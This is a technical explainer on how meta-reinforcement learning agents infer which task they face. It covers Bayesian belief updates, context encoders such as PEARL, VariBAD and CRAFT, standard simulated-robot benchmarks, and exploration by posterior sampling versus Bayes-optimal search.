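# Task inference in meta-reinforcement learning: how agents work out which task they face, and why most of them need a reward signal to do it

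## What does it mean to infer a task in meta-reinforcement learning?

In meta-reinforcement learning, researchers train an agent on many related tasks so that it can learn to handle a new one after a little experience. The new task differs from the earlier ones in some way the agent cannot observe directly, such as where a goal lies, how fast a robot should run or how slippery the ground is. Task inference means working out that missing fact from experience, which in most systems consists of the states the agent has passed through, the actions it took and the rewards that followed.

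Meta-reinforcement learning is meant to help agents learn new tasks faster. The best Atari-playing programs of the mid-2010s needed tens of thousands of episodes per game, or nearly 40 days of nonstop play according to *RL²* (Duan, Schulman and colleagues, 2016), compared with two hours for a human player. Duan and colleagues attributed the gap largely to the lack of a good prior, without which a standard agent has to learn about the world from scratch. An agent can acquire that prior by training across many tasks.

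### One task

At each step, a reinforcement learning agent observes a state and chooses an action. For a simulated running robot, the state is roughly the positions and velocities of its joints, and the action is the forces at those joints. The environment then moves to a next state and returns a number called the reward. The dynamics determine how likely each next state is, given the current state and action, and the reward function determines the reward. The agent chooses actions using a policy, which maps each state to a probability for every action.

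A Markov decision process, or MDP, combines these pieces. In the notation of *A Survey of Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (Beck, Vuorio and colleagues, 2023), it consists of a set of states, a set of actions, dynamics P(s′ | s, a), a distribution of starting states, a reward function R(s, a), a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, and a horizon T, the length of an episode. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action, not on how the agent reached that state. The return of an episode is the discounted sum of its rewards, r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, so a γ below 1 gives earlier rewards more weight.

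In ordinary reinforcement learning, the agent looks for the policy with the highest expected return in a single MDP. It does not know the dynamics or the reward function in advance and has to learn about them by acting. But the policy it learns does not need memory, because the Markov property ensures that a policy that depends only on the current state can do as well as any other.

### A distribution of tasks

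Meta-reinforcement learning replaces the single MDP of standard reinforcement learning with a probability distribution over MDPs, each of which is called a task. The tasks usually share their states and actions but differ in the reward function, the dynamics or both. Hoppmann and Scholz (2026), in *Meta-Learning and Meta-Reinforcement Learning*, give the example of a racing game in which the slipperiness of the track varies. The controls, the route and the reward for finishing stay the same, but the car responds differently in curves. An agent that already knows how to drive only has to infer how slippery the track is.

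Learning then happens in two phases. During meta-training, the agent practices on many tasks from the distribution, and a slow outer learning process makes it better at adapting. During adaptation, which many papers call "meta-testing", the trained agent meets a new task and has a few episodes to adjust to it. Beck and colleagues call the whole encounter with one task a trial, and they measure success by the expected return over the trial's episodes. The experimenter may exclude the first K episodes from this measure so that the agent can take risks in them. With K = 0, every reward counts from the first step. Adaptation is fast, but meta-training needs far more data than ordinary training on one task, and the trained agent may do poorly on tasks unlike those it trained on.

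An agent's context is the data it has gathered so far in the current task. In *Efficient Off-Policy Meta-Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Context Variables*, Rakelly, Zhou and colleagues (2019) define it as a collection of transitions, each consisting of a state, an action, a reward and the next state. If the agent also had a true description of the task, the problem would reduce to multi-task reinforcement learning, which is easier because the agent doesn't have to work out which task it faces. Beck and colleagues describe task inference as an attempt to move the meta-reinforcement learning problem into this easier setting.

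### The task as a hidden variable

*Meta Reinforcement Learning As Task Inference* (Humplik, Galashov et al., 2019) formalizes this idea by combining the tasks into one decision process. Its state is the pair (x, w), where x is the ordinary state and w describes the task, such as the coordinates of a goal, a target speed or a friction coefficient. At the start, w is drawn at random from the distribution p(w). It then stays fixed while x changes according to that task's dynamics. The agent sees x but never w, which makes this a partially observable MDP, a decision process in which the agent sees only part of the state. The hidden part is unusually simple here because it never changes.

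Although many partially observable problems leave the reward out of the agent's observations, Beck and colleagues include the latest reward because w may contain an unknown reward function, and the agent needs information about it.

The agent cannot know w, but it can hold a belief, a probability distribution over the possible tasks given everything that has happened so far. Write τ for that history. Humplik and colleagues show that

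p(w | τ) ∝ p(w) · p₀(x₀ | w) · ∏ₖ P(xₖ₊₁ | xₖ, aₖ, w) · R(rₖ | xₖ, aₖ, xₖ₊₁, w)

where the product runs over all the steps taken so far. The sign ∝ means "proportional to": one computes the right-hand side for each candidate task and then divides by the total, so that the probabilities sum to one. The factor p(w) is the prior, the frequency of the task in the family. The factor p₀ is the probability of the starting state under task w, and it drops out if every task starts in the same way. P is the probability that the agent would have moved as it did if w were the true task, and R is the probability of the reward it received, here written as a distribution because rewards can be noisy. A candidate gains whenever it made the observed events likelier than its rivals did. If tasks share their dynamics, the P factors cancel and all the evidence has to come through the reward.

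In one of Humplik and colleagues' test problems, a rolling robot looks for an invisible target in a square. It receives a reward of 1 with probability 1/(1 + d²), capped at 0.5, where d is its distance from the target. Suppose two equally likely candidate targets remain, one at distance 1 and the other at distance 3. The chance of a reward is then 0.5 if the near candidate is the target and 0.1 if the far one is. If a reward arrives, the agent's belief in the near candidate should rise from 1/2 to 5/6. If none arrives, it should fall to about 0.36. Neither outcome is conclusive, so the agent has to combine many such observations as it moves.

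### Why the belief is enough to act on

The history gets longer at every step, while the belief remains a single distribution over tasks. Humplik and colleagues prove that the belief can replace the history without losing any useful information. The probability of the next state and the expected reward are both averages over the tasks, weighted by the belief. To get the next belief, the agent multiplies each b(w) by the P and R factors for the latest transition, then rescales. None of these calculations uses earlier events. The current state and belief together therefore have the Markov property that the state alone had lost, and some optimal policy depends only on this pair. Statisticians call a summary like the belief a sufficient statistic.

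Adding the belief to the state turns the partially observable problem back into an ordinary but very large MDP, called a Bayes-adaptive MDP. *Exploration in Approximate Hyper-State Space for Meta Reinforcement Learning* (2020) traces the construction to work by Duff and Barto in 2002 and calls the combined state and belief a "hyper-state". The optimal policy for a Bayes-adaptive MDP is the Bayes-optimal policy, which has the highest expected return given the agent's uncertainty about the task. *Meta-RL with Bayesian Linear Task Models* (2025) still starts from this decision process, and separates the unknown parameters into those for the dynamics and those for the reward.

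Recovering w is sufficient but not necessary, however. Beck and colleagues point out that an agent only has to identify the differences between tasks that change the best policy. In their running example, a robot cook in an unfamiliar kitchen has to learn where the stove is but can ignore the amount of oxygen in the air. So in practice, "inferring the task" usually means recovering only as much of w as affects what the agent should do.

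The formula contains no term for the policy that chose the actions. The full probability of a history does include the probability of each action, but the policy saw only the history and not w, so that factor is the same for every candidate task and cancels in the rescaling. Two policies that produced the same history would therefore justify the same belief. Humplik and colleagues rely on this result to train their belief network on old trajectories from a replay buffer, a store of past experience. The policy still affects which histories are likely, and an agent that stands still may learn very little.

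The action term cancels only when the acting policy has no access to w. If an expert who knows the goal walks straight towards it, the direction of the walk is evidence about w, and the action term has to stay in the formula. The result also applies to the exact posterior, which a trained network only approximates. In the semicircle problem described below, Humplik and colleagues found that their network predicted the task less well on histories from the current policy than on stored histories. Penalizing the amount of information that the network passed along narrowed the gap.

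### Three families of methods

Exact beliefs are impractical to compute in all but the simplest problems. Computing them requires knowing the dynamics and reward distribution of every candidate task, and planning with them requires searching a space of probability distributions. Meta-reinforcement learning needs only sample tasks to train on. Beck and colleagues divide its methods into parameterised policy gradients, black-box methods and task inference, based on how much structure the designer builds into the adaptation procedure.

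Policy-gradient methods adapt by ordinary learning from a well-chosen starting point. The standard example is MAML, which Finn, Abbeel and Levine (2017), in *Model-Agnostic Meta-Learning for Fast Adaptation of Deep Networks*, introduced. In a new task the agent runs its initial policy, with weights θ, for some episodes. It then estimates the direction in which a change of weights would raise the return J, and takes a step that way:

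θ′ = θ + α∇J(θ)

where α is the step size. Meta-training tests the policy with weights θ′ on fresh episodes and changes the original θ so that the return after the step goes up, which means differentiating through the update itself. Nothing in the system represents w, and whatever the agent learns about the task ends up in the adjusted weights. In Finn and colleagues' experiments with simulated running robots, two or three such steps gave good performance. Each step took 20 episodes of up to 200 time steps (40 episodes in one problem), so thousands of time steps could pass before the agent's behaviour changed at all. In return, the procedure is still a general learning algorithm, and it can keep improving on a task that resembles nothing in meta-training.

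Black-box methods, of which RL² is the best known, adapt using a network with memory. The network reads each new state, action and reward and updates its internal activity, which persists from one episode to the next within a trial. Its weights do not change during adaptation. Meta-training selects for high return over whole trials, so where different tasks call for different behaviour, a network can score well only if it keeps track of the evidence somehow, even though it is not explicitly trained to form a belief. Such agents can react at once. In Beck and colleagues' example of the robot cook, an agent that estimates gradients may touch a hot stove several times before its estimate is any good, while a memory network can learn to touch it no more than once. However, these networks often fail on tasks outside the training distribution.

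Task-inference methods train part of the system specifically to estimate w, using a separate objective, and give the estimate to the policy as an extra input. Humplik and colleagues use the true task description as the training target, which is possible because the designer of a meta-training set usually knows it. Other methods don't use the description. VariBAD learns to predict rewards and next states, and PEARL learns through its estimates of future return. The argument for task inference is that theory already gives the form of the right answer, a distribution over tasks, so there is little point in making a network rediscover it from returns alone. However, Beck and colleagues note that training for anything other than return may reduce return, and that the approach fails when a new task has no counterpart among the representations the system learned. The posterior formula has the same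 limit, since a task with a prior probability of zero keeps a probability of zero whatever the evidence.

The categories of meta-reinforcement learning methods overlap. Task-inference methods mostly use the same networks as black-box methods, and Beck and colleagues acknowledge that task inference could be counted as a subset of the black-box category. Hoppmann and Scholz treat task inference as part of memory-based learning. Rakelly and colleagues use "context-based" for any method in which a network takes experience as input, which includes both memory networks and explicit inference.

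### The standard test problems

Much of the experimental evidence comes from a few problems with simulated robots. The "cheetah" runs within a vertical plane, the "ant" has four legs and moves in three dimensions, and the "walker" is another running robot.

| Problem | What the agent does not know | What varies | One published version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheetah, target speed | How fast to run | Reward | Finn and colleagues: speeds from 0 to 2 |
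| Ant, direction | Which way to run | Reward | Finn and colleagues: forward or backward |
| Ant, goal | Where to go | Reward | Rakelly and colleagues: 100 training goals, 30 test goals |
| Point robot on a semicircle | Where on the arc the goal lies | Reward | Rakelly and colleagues: 100 training goals, 100 test goals |
| Walker with altered physics | The physical parameters of the simulation | Dynamics | Rakelly and colleagues: 40 training tasks, 10 test tasks |

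In Finn and colleagues' version of the cheetah problem, the reward is minus the absolute difference between the robot's speed and the target speed. A robot running at 1.0 that receives −0.5 can conclude that the target is either 0.5 or 1.5. If it speeds up to 1.2 and receives −0.3, the target is 1.5. Two rewards are enough to identify the task, and the main difficulty is getting the robot to run. A reward that is informative at almost every step, like this one, is called dense.

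In the semicircle problem, by contrast, moving a point across a plane is easy, but finding the goal is hard. Rakelly and colleagues' version uses a sparse reward, which arrives only within a fixed radius of the goal (they tried 0.2 and 0.8), so the agent gets the same signal everywhere outside it. Humplik and colleagues represent the belief in their own semicircle problem with ten intervals along the arc. If all ten are equally likely at the start, a robot that has searched three without finding the goal should put probability 1/7 on each of the others. Meta-training under sparse reward is so difficult that Rakelly and colleagues used a dense reward for it and kept the sparse one for adaptation.

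Published versions of the same problem also differ, so a "cheetah velocity" score in one paper is a poor guide to a score in another. Humplik and colleagues use target speeds from 3 to 10. *Adaptive Policy Backbone via Shared Network* (2025) trains on speeds from 0 to 3 and then tests at −2, which is outside the training distribution and requires the cheetah to run backwards.

In the walker problem, the robot's objective is always to move forward, and it must find out from its own movements how its altered body behaves. Rakelly and colleagues compared methods on six locomotion problems, of which five varied the reward and only this one varied the dynamics.

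## How does a context encoder turn experience into an estimate of the task?

An agent would need a model of every candidate task to apply the posterior formula exactly, and it does not have one. Task-inference methods instead use a context encoder, a neural network that takes the transitions gathered so far and outputs an estimate of the task. The estimate is usually a task embedding, a short vector of numbers z, which the policy receives along with the current state. The meaning of these numbers is not set in advance but learned during meta-training, which adjusts the encoder to reduce a training error. The choice of error determines which differences between tasks z records.

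Statisticians call this approach amortized inference. The computationally demanding part, learning to infer the task from evidence, happens once during meta-training. In a new task, the agent only has to run the network. Most later encoders build on three designs from 2019, which differ in how they combine evidence over time and in what the encoder is trained to predict.

### PEARL: a product of Gaussians

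The posterior formula multiplies one term per transition, and the order of the terms makes no difference. Rakelly and colleagues gave the same property to PEARL, whose name stands for "probabilistic embeddings for actor-critic RL". Its encoder takes a single transition cₙ and outputs a mean μₙ and a variance σₙ², which define a Gaussian distribution over z. The same network processes every transition in the context separately, and PEARL multiplies the results:

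q(z | c₁, …, c_N) ∝ N(z; μ₁, σ₁²) × … × N(z; μ_N, σ_N²)

A product of Gaussians is another Gaussian. Its precision, which is one divided by its variance, is the sum of the factors' precisions. Its mean is the average of the factors' means, weighted by precision. Suppose z has one dimension and the context holds two transitions, one giving a mean of 1 and a variance of 1, the other a mean of 2 and a variance of 0.5. The precisions are 1 and 2, so the combined variance is 1/3 and the combined mean is (1 × 1 + 2 × 2)/3 = 1.67. The mean is closer to 2 because the second transition gave the more precise estimate, and the combined variance is smaller than that of either transition alone. The encoder should give a very large variance to a transition that carries no information about the task, so that it barely affects the product.

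The calculation takes little compute and works for a context of any length, but it limits which beliefs the encoder can represent. In the target-speed example, the cheetah's first reward is consistent with targets of 0.5 and 1.5, and its second with 0.9 and 1.5, so only 1.5 fits both. If z were simply the target speed, Gaussians with the same centre and spread as these two pairs would have means of 1.0 and 1.2, and their product would centre on about 1.15 instead of 1.5. But z need not be the speed itself, and because it has several dimensions, training may find coordinates in which averaging works. In practice, PEARL does well on this problem.

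The product also treats every transition as independent evidence, an assumption that *VariBAD* (Zintgraf, Shiarlis and colleagues, 2019) calls restrictive. For example, ten copies of the same transition cut the variance tenfold, even if rewards have no noise and the copies give the agent no new information.

### How PEARL trains its encoder

PEARL is an actor-critic method. The actor is the policy, and the critic is a network Q(s, a, z) that estimates the return from taking action a in state s and then following the policy, in the task that z represents. During meta-training, the agent starts each training task with an empty context and draws z from a Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 1. It acts on that z for a whole episode, stores the transitions in that task's replay buffer, encodes them and draws a new z.

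After gathering data this way, PEARL updates its networks. For each task it draws one batch of transitions as context for the encoder and a separate batch for the actor and critic. The encoder and the critic both change so as to reduce

[Q(s, a, z) − (r + γV(s′, z))]² + β · KL(q(z | c) ‖ N(0, 1))

where V(s′, z) is the estimated value of the next state. The left-hand term is the critic's error, the mismatch between its estimate and the reward it received plus what it expects to follow. This error can teach the encoder about tasks because the same action has different values in different tasks. Running faster than 1.0 pays if the target speed is 2 and costs reward if the target is 0.5, and a critic with the same z for both would have to settle on a compromise that is wrong for each. The gradient of the error therefore pushes the encoder to give them different embeddings. It can pass through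 the random draw of z because PEARL computes z as the mean plus the standard deviation times a random number, which makes z differentiable in both. The actor treats z as a fixed input, so its own loss does not affect the encoder.

The KL divergence in the other term measures how far one distribution is from another. Between a one-dimensional Gaussian and the unit Gaussian, it equals ½(μ² + σ² − 1 − ln σ²). This comes to 1.6 for the combined estimate in the example above, 0.5 for the transition with mean 1 and variance 1 on its own, and 0 for an encoder that ignores its context. The term therefore penalizes informative embeddings, so training favors them only where they improve the critic's predictions enough to outweigh the penalty. Rakelly and colleagues meant this to keep irrelevant details of the training tasks out of z. Their paper writes the objective as a quantity to maximize but puts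 a plus sign before the KL term. The sign should be a minus, as it is in *OCEAN* (Ren, Zhu and colleagues, 2020).

On six locomotion problems, with three random seeds each, PEARL needed 20 to 100 times fewer samples in meta-training than MAML, RL² and a third policy-gradient method, ProMP. Its final performance was 50 to 100% better in five of the six. Two of the problems contain only two tasks, running forward and running backward, so the agent never has to infer an unfamiliar task in them. The encoder is only part of the reason PEARL needs fewer samples. Zintgraf and colleagues attribute its efficiency to data reuse, since PEARL's actor and critic learn from everything in the buffer, while the competing methods learn only from data that their current policy has just gathered. The encoder makes this reuse workable. Rakelly and colleagues tried an off-policy agent whose recurrent network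 had to handle both inference and control, and could not get reasonable results from it.

On the target-speed cheetah, replacing PEARL's product of Gaussians with a recurrent network slowed training but left performance about the same. Performance fell steeply only when the actor and critic also had to learn from whole trajectories instead of unordered transitions. So on this problem, shuffled data for the actor and critic matters much more than the order-free encoder, which is mainly a convenience.

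The source of the context also made a large difference. PEARL normally samples it from the most recent data, which it re-collects every 1,000 training steps. Sampling from the entire buffer hurt performance significantly, though using the same batch for the context and for the actor and critic helped. The encoder only approximates the posterior, and in a new task its contexts will come from the finished policy and look little like those from early in training. With an exact posterior, old data would be as good as new, because the policy that gathered it cancels out of the formula.

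### VariBAD: a belief that changes at every step

PEARL revises z only between episodes, whereas VariBAD (short for "variational Bayes-adaptive deep RL") updates its estimate of z after every step. Its encoder is a recurrent network, which has memory, like the one in RL². At each step it takes in the latest action, reward and state, and outputs the mean and variance of a Gaussian over z. In Zintgraf and colleagues' experiments, z had five dimensions.

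To train the encoder, they add a decoder, a network that receives z and has to predict what happens in the task. Ideally, training would maximize the probability that the model gives to each observed trajectory, but that requires averaging over every possible z. VariBAD instead maximizes a quantity that can never exceed the logarithm of this probability, the evidence lower bound:

log p(τ) ≥ E[log p(τ | z)] − KL(q(z | τ₀:ₜ) ‖ p(z))

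Here τ is the whole trial, τ₀:ₜ is the part up to the current step t, and E stands for the average over values of z drawn from the encoder's belief q(z | τ₀:ₜ). The model takes the actions as given, since they come from the policy and not from the task. The prediction term then splits into a sum over steps:

log p(τ | z) = log p(s₀ | z) + Σᵢ [log p(sᵢ₊₁ | sᵢ, aᵢ, z) + log p(rᵢ₊₁ | sᵢ, aᵢ, sᵢ₊₁, z)]

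These are the logarithms of the factors in the posterior formula, with z in place of the true description w. The KL term again keeps the belief close to a prior. PEARL's prior never changes, but VariBAD uses the unit Gaussian at first and then its belief from the previous step, so the penalty applies to each change in the belief.

The inequality holds because the logarithm of an average is at least as large as the average of the logarithms. The gap between the two sides is the KL divergence between the encoder's belief and the posterior given the whole trial. Early in a trial, no encoder can reliably close this gap, because it has received data only from the beginning.

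VariBAD's decoder must reconstruct the trial so far, as an ordinary autoencoder would, and also predict the rest, including rewards in states that the agent has not yet reached. This is possible in meta-training because the complete trial is already stored. If the decoder only had to reproduce the past, z could be a compressed list of the rewards so far. For the decoder to predict the future, z must also encode what those rewards imply. For example, when the robot has searched three of the semicircle's ten intervals without finding the reward, z must encode that each of the other seven has a one-in-seven chance of containing it.

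Zintgraf and colleagues observed this kind of inference in a five-by-five grid with a hidden goal. As the agent moved, the decoder predicted no reward in visited cells and still assigned some probability of reward to the rest. When the agent found the goal, the variance of z dropped almost to zero.

VariBAD's policy receives the mean and variance of z, whereas PEARL's receives a single sample. The optimal policy depends on the state and the whole belief, and a sample discards part of the belief. If the goal is equally likely to be on the left or the right, a sample may indicate "left", just as it would if the agent were certain the goal was there. The variance distinguishes the two cases, so the policy can learn to look for more evidence when the agent is uncertain and go straight to the goal when it is certain. In early trials, Humplik and colleagues found that policies performed worse when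 given samples from the belief than when given the belief network's internal representation.

VariBAD's encoder could learn from the policy's return as well as from the lower bound. Zintgraf and colleagues found this unnecessary and stopped the policy's gradient from reaching the encoder. They therefore didn't have to balance two objectives, and training was faster because the recurrent network did not have to run again for each policy update. They report rough training times on the cheetah-direction problem of 48 hours for VariBAD, 60 for RL² and 24 for PEARL. The agent does not use the decoder after meta-training.

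VariBAD's general method predicts both states and rewards, but Zintgraf and colleagues used only a reward decoder in all the simulated-robot experiments. They did so even for the walker, where the dynamics vary and the objective stays the same, because the reward decoder alone performed better.

### Belief networks trained on labels

In PEARL and VariBAD, what z represents is learned during training. Humplik and colleagues instead choose what the network should infer, which is some privileged information h that the designer has about each training task, such as the goal's position. Their belief network, a recurrent network separate from the policy, takes the history τ as input and outputs a probability distribution over h. The training loss is −log b(h | τ), where b(h | τ) is the probability the network assigned to the correct value of h.

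The true posterior always gives the lowest average loss, so a flexible enough network trained on this loss should come close to it. For example, if the goal is equally likely to be in any of ten intervals at the start, then across all the training histories in which the robot has searched the same three in vain, it lies in each of the other seven equally often. A network that gives each of those seven a probability of 1/7, which is the true posterior, has an average loss of ln 7, or 1.95. One that still gives all ten intervals equal probability has a loss of ln 10, or 2.30. One that gives 0.7 to one of the seven and 0.05 to each of the other six does even worse, with an average loss of 2.62.

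Humplik and colleagues tried several kinds of label. The most informative is the task description w. They also used the action that an expert agent trained on that one task would take, the task's index in the list of training tasks, and an embedding learned earlier by a policy that knew which task it was in. The index and the expert action require only that the designer can return to the same training task, so they can be used even when nobody can describe the task with a few numbers.

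Humplik and colleagues compared the labels on a problem called Numpad. A rolling robot moves over a three-by-three grid of tiles and has to visit up to four neighbouring tiles in an order it does not know. Tiles light up while the robot follows the sequence, and a wrong tile resets the lights. The robot gets a reward of 1 the first time it completes each valid part of the sequence, and after finding the whole sequence it can earn more by repeating it. To do well, it has to remember events from more than 100 steps earlier, including failed attempts. Of the 704 possible sequences, they used 90% for training and kept the rest for validation. During training, but not evaluation, they showed the agent a random part of the sequence to help it learn the necessary movements.

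Task descriptions were the best target. The other labels also helped, but agents that learned from expert actions or pre-trained embeddings overfitted more to the training sequences. Humplik and colleagues suggest that the structure of a description makes learning easier. Two sequences that differ only in their last tile have nearly identical descriptions, but their indices don't show this similarity. The network learned some of this structure. After the agent found that a sequence began in the lower left corner and continued to the bottom centre, the network concentrated its probability for the third tile on the neighbours of the second.

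The agents did not fully generalize to the held-out sequences, even after training on more than 600 others. In simpler problems, 100 tasks or fewer had been enough. Knowing the right answer for every training task evidently does not guarantee correct inference on new ones.

Humplik and colleagues also tested whether the belief network needs to be separate. In the alternative, they used the same labels to train an extra output of the actor and critic networks, so the same internal features had to serve both inference and control. The separate network did better on Numpad. Like Zintgraf and colleagues, they did not train the belief network with gradients from the actor or critic.

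### What each training signal keeps

| Method | What the encoder learns to predict | What meta-training requires | What the policy receives |
|---|---|---|---|
| PEARL | The return of each action | Rewards, and a record of which task each transition came from | One sample of z |
| VariBAD | Past and future rewards, and optionally states | Whole trials with rewards | The mean and variance of z |
| Belief network of Humplik and colleagues | A task description, expert action, index or embedding | The chosen label for every training task, and rewards to train the policy | The belief network's internal features |

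Predicting returns has the advantage that z only needs to record differences that affect how well the agent does. In Beck and colleagues' kitchen example, training with a critic does not push the encoder to record the amount of oxygen in the air, whereas training with a decoder that must predict every observation does, if the observations include the oxygen level. A task description contains whatever its designer included, even if it is irrelevant.

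Returns depend on the current policy as well as the task. If an agent never finds any of the hidden goals, it earns the same return in every task, so training its critic to predict returns can't help the encoder tell tasks apart. Training a decoder to predict rewards fails for the same reason. Task labels still differ, so they can begin to teach the encoder which tasks a failed search rules out. Humplik and colleagues trained with sparse rewards alone, whereas Rakelly and colleagues resorted to dense rewards for meta-training.

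Experiments have not settled which training signal is best. Rakelly et al. found that training PEARL's encoder to predict values worked better than training it to reconstruct states and rewards or to maximize the actor's return. Zintgraf et al. and Humplik et al. got good results without training their encoders on the critic's error. These results don't necessarily conflict, because the agents also differed in their encoders, their learning algorithms and what they gave the policy. Recent systems still use the critic's error. *Few-Shot Learning for Dynamic Operations of Automated Electric Taxi Fleets* (2026), for instance, combines it with a gradient that favors embeddings that speed up later adaptation.

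*Meta-RL with Bayesian Linear Task Models* lists amortization gaps and posterior collapse as difficulties of training on the evidence lower bound. An amortization gap arises because one network handles every context, so it fits each one less well than a calculation made for that context alone. In posterior collapse, the encoder outputs the prior whatever the context, so the KL penalty is zero and z contains no information about the task. *Learning Task Belief Similarity with Latent Dynamics for Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2025) supplements reconstruction by training a belief on how similar tasks are to one another. A KL penalty keeps this belief close to one trained by reconstruction, since similarity alone may omit details that the agent needs.

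A context encoder can also be trained without a separate training signal. *MATE* (2026) argues that explicit task inference usually requires extra losses, decoders or assumptions about the shape of the posterior. Its agent keeps an order-independent memory of transitions, much like PEARL's, but is trained entirely on the reinforcement-learning objective, as in RL². This suggests that the posterior's order-independence is useful even when the encoder is not trained to identify tasks.

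### Encoders of 2025 and 2026

Hoppmann and Scholz call PEARL a "frequently used benchmark", and recent systems still reuse its parts. *MAVEN* (2026) flies a quadrotor whose dynamics vary. It trains a PEARL-style encoder on stored data and a policy only on fresh data, and after training it infers the dynamics in real time on an onboard computer. *VariBASed* (2026) keeps variational belief learning but adds planning, which uses more computation to choose each action so that the networks get better training data.

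Other work has relaxed the assumption that one fixed Gaussian can describe a task. Opening a door involves reaching, grasping, turning and pulling, and a single z that stays constant for an episode cannot represent which stage the agent has reached. Ren and colleagues used two embeddings, one for the whole task and another that a recurrent network updates during the episode. They also let the whole-task embedding follow distributions other than a Gaussian, such as a distribution over discrete options.

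*TIMRL* (Qi, Li and Huang, 2025) uses a mixture of Gaussians, with one component for each class of task. A transformer, a network that relates each element of a sequence to the others, processes the context and selects a component. The transformer learns from class labels and the components learn by predicting next states and rewards, so the method combines supervised training with reconstruction. Qi and colleagues tested it on simulated robots whose objective could change at any moment. The transformer identified the class correctly about 95% of the time in most problems, and about 80% in one with three classes. When they replaced its selection with a random one, learning slowed or failed, which confirms that the policy depended on the transformer's selection.

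The drop to 80% may be related to the training loss, which is the squared difference between the predicted and the true class number. This loss penalizes confusing class 1 with class 3 more than confusing it with class 2, even though the numbering is arbitrary. The approach also needs a designer who can sort the tasks into classes beforehand.

*Wavelet Predictive Representations for Non-Stationary Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) uses neither classes nor labels to handle tasks that change without warning. Its encoder produces one embedding per transition, and a second network treats the resulting sequence as a signal. That network uses learned filters to separate slow trends from quick fluctuations, and it also learns to predict how the sequence will continue. The filters are modelled on wavelets, a standard tool for analysing signals whose frequency changes over time.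 A simple feedforward encoder proved more stable here than a recurrent one, which tended to forget earlier changes.

Wang and colleagues tested the method, WISDOM, on eight problems from Meta-World, a collection of simulated robot-arm tasks. The target moved about every 60 steps. At unlocking a door, WISDOM succeeded 92% of the time, compared with 68% for the best competing method and 10% for PEARL. SAC, the standard algorithm PEARL is built on, does no task inference and succeeded 2% of the time. But SAC nearly matched WISDOM at closing a faucet (98% against 99.9%) and equaled it at closing a door (both 100%). Those two problems therefore provide little information about task inference, and the evidence for the encoder comes mainly from the other six.

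*Context Representation via Action-Free Transformer Encoder-Decoder for Meta Reinforcement Learning* (Soufi Enayati, Honari and Najjaran, December 2025) makes the most radical change to the context itself by leaving out the agent's actions. Its system, CRAFT, infers the task from states and rewards. One part of a transformer processes the sequence of states and another processes the sequence of rewards. Cross-attention then combines them. It compares the states to decide how much weight each time step should get, then uses the weights to average the information from the rewards. A mask prevents any step from drawing on later ones. The result gives the mean and variance of a five-dimensional Gaussian, as in VariBAD. The transformer is trained on a lower bound similar to VariBAD's, separately from the policy.

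Soufi Enayati and colleagues give two reasons for leaving out actions. They want the estimate to describe the environment rather than a particular policy's behaviour, and they want to be able to pre-train the encoder on recordings without actions, such as demonstrations by a person operating the robot. They assume that, over a long enough trajectory, states alone predict the next state and the reward almost as well as states and actions together.

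Whether this assumption is safe depends on what varies between tasks. If the tasks share their dynamics and the reward depends only on the states, the posterior is the same with or without the actions. If the dynamics vary, the actions matter. A small movement might mean that the robot pushed gently on a slippery floor or hard on a rough one. Without the action, the encoder needs information about how hard the policy usually pushes to estimate which is likelier. The policy term that cancels from the full posterior then returns, so the estimate depends on the policy, which the design is meant to prevent.

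The tests used ML-10, a part of Meta-World with ten kinds of training task and five held-out kinds, each in 50 variations. The main competitor was SDVT, an extension of VariBAD that represents a task as a mixture of subtasks and gives the policy extra practice on imagined mixtures. The mean success rates were:

| Method | Training tasks | Held-out tasks | All tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| CRAFT | 0.690 | 0.190 | 0.520 |
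| CRAFT with a state decoder | 0.580 | 0.180 | 0.450 |
| SDVT | 0.660 | 0.237 | 0.530 |
| VariBAD | 0.450 | 0.100 | 0.330 |

CRAFT clearly beats VariBAD, but its lead over SDVT on training tasks is small compared with the variation between runs, which is close to 0.2 for several tasks. SDVT does better on the held-out tasks, where every method succeeds less than a quarter of the time. Soufi Enayati and colleagues attribute SDVT's result there to its extra practice. The comparison with VariBAD shows that an encoder can work without actions as input on these tasks, but it does not isolate the effect of removing them because the two methods also differ in architecture.

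Adding a decoder that predicts the next state made CRAFT worse. Zintgraf and colleagues had similarly found that VariBAD worked best when it predicted only rewards. Soufi Enayati and colleagues regard the reward function as the truest definition of a task when tasks share their states and actions, and their encoder depends on it throughout. The encoder could train on demonstrations without recorded actions, but only if someone supplied the rewards.

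## How should an agent act while it does not yet know the task?

The agent's own actions determine what evidence it gets, so even a perfect encoder can't identify the task if the robot never leaves the centre of the semicircle. At every step the agent must choose between earning reward under its current belief about the task (exploitation) and improving that belief to earn more later (exploration).

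### Posterior sampling and Bayes-optimal search

Posterior sampling, or Thompson sampling, is a simple way to choose actions while the task is uncertain. The agent draws one task from its belief, spends an episode following the best policy for that task, updates the belief with what happened, and draws again. Planning is relatively easy because each drawn task is an ordinary MDP. PEARL explores this way, with a sample of z representing the drawn task.

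A Bayes-optimal policy explores only when doing so raises the expected return over the remaining time, so giving up immediate reward to explore can be worthwhile early in a trial but pointless near the end.

Zintgraf and colleagues compared the two strategies in their five-by-five grid. The agent starts in the bottom left corner, and the goal may be in any cell except those around the start. The agent receives a reward of 1 for each step on the goal and -0.1 for each step elsewhere. After 15 steps it returns to the corner, but the goal stays in place. The Bayes-optimal agent searches through the cells that could still hold the goal until it finds it. The posterior-sampling agent picks one candidate cell, takes the shortest route there and then picks another, often crossing cells it has already searched.

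From the second episode, the Bayes-optimal agent earned as much reward as an agent that knew the goal from the start. VariBAD reached that level in the third episode, and posterior sampling needed about six. VariBAD had trained to maximize its return over four episodes, or 60 steps. It learned exactly Bayes-optimal behaviour in 4 of 20 training runs. RL² never did, but it came very close. Both usually fell short because the cells they left to search in the second episode did not all lie on one shortest path from the corner. In a problem this small, the explicit belief therefore improves the search little. Most of the advantage over posterior sampling comes from training a policy on its return over the whole trial.

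### One goal per episode, or a sweep

Rakelly and colleagues tested posterior sampling on their sparse-reward semicircle task. PEARL began to adapt after about five trajectories on average. It outperformed MAESN, an earlier method that also represents the task with random variables but adjusts them by gradient descent. PEARL also needed only about 1 million steps of meta-training, compared with about 100 million for MAESN.

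A version of PEARL whose encoder output a single point instead of a distribution could not solve the problem. Without uncertainty in z, only the individual actions are random, and random movements rarely carry the robot to a distant part of the arc. Sampling z once and keeping it for the whole episode makes the robot head for one destination.

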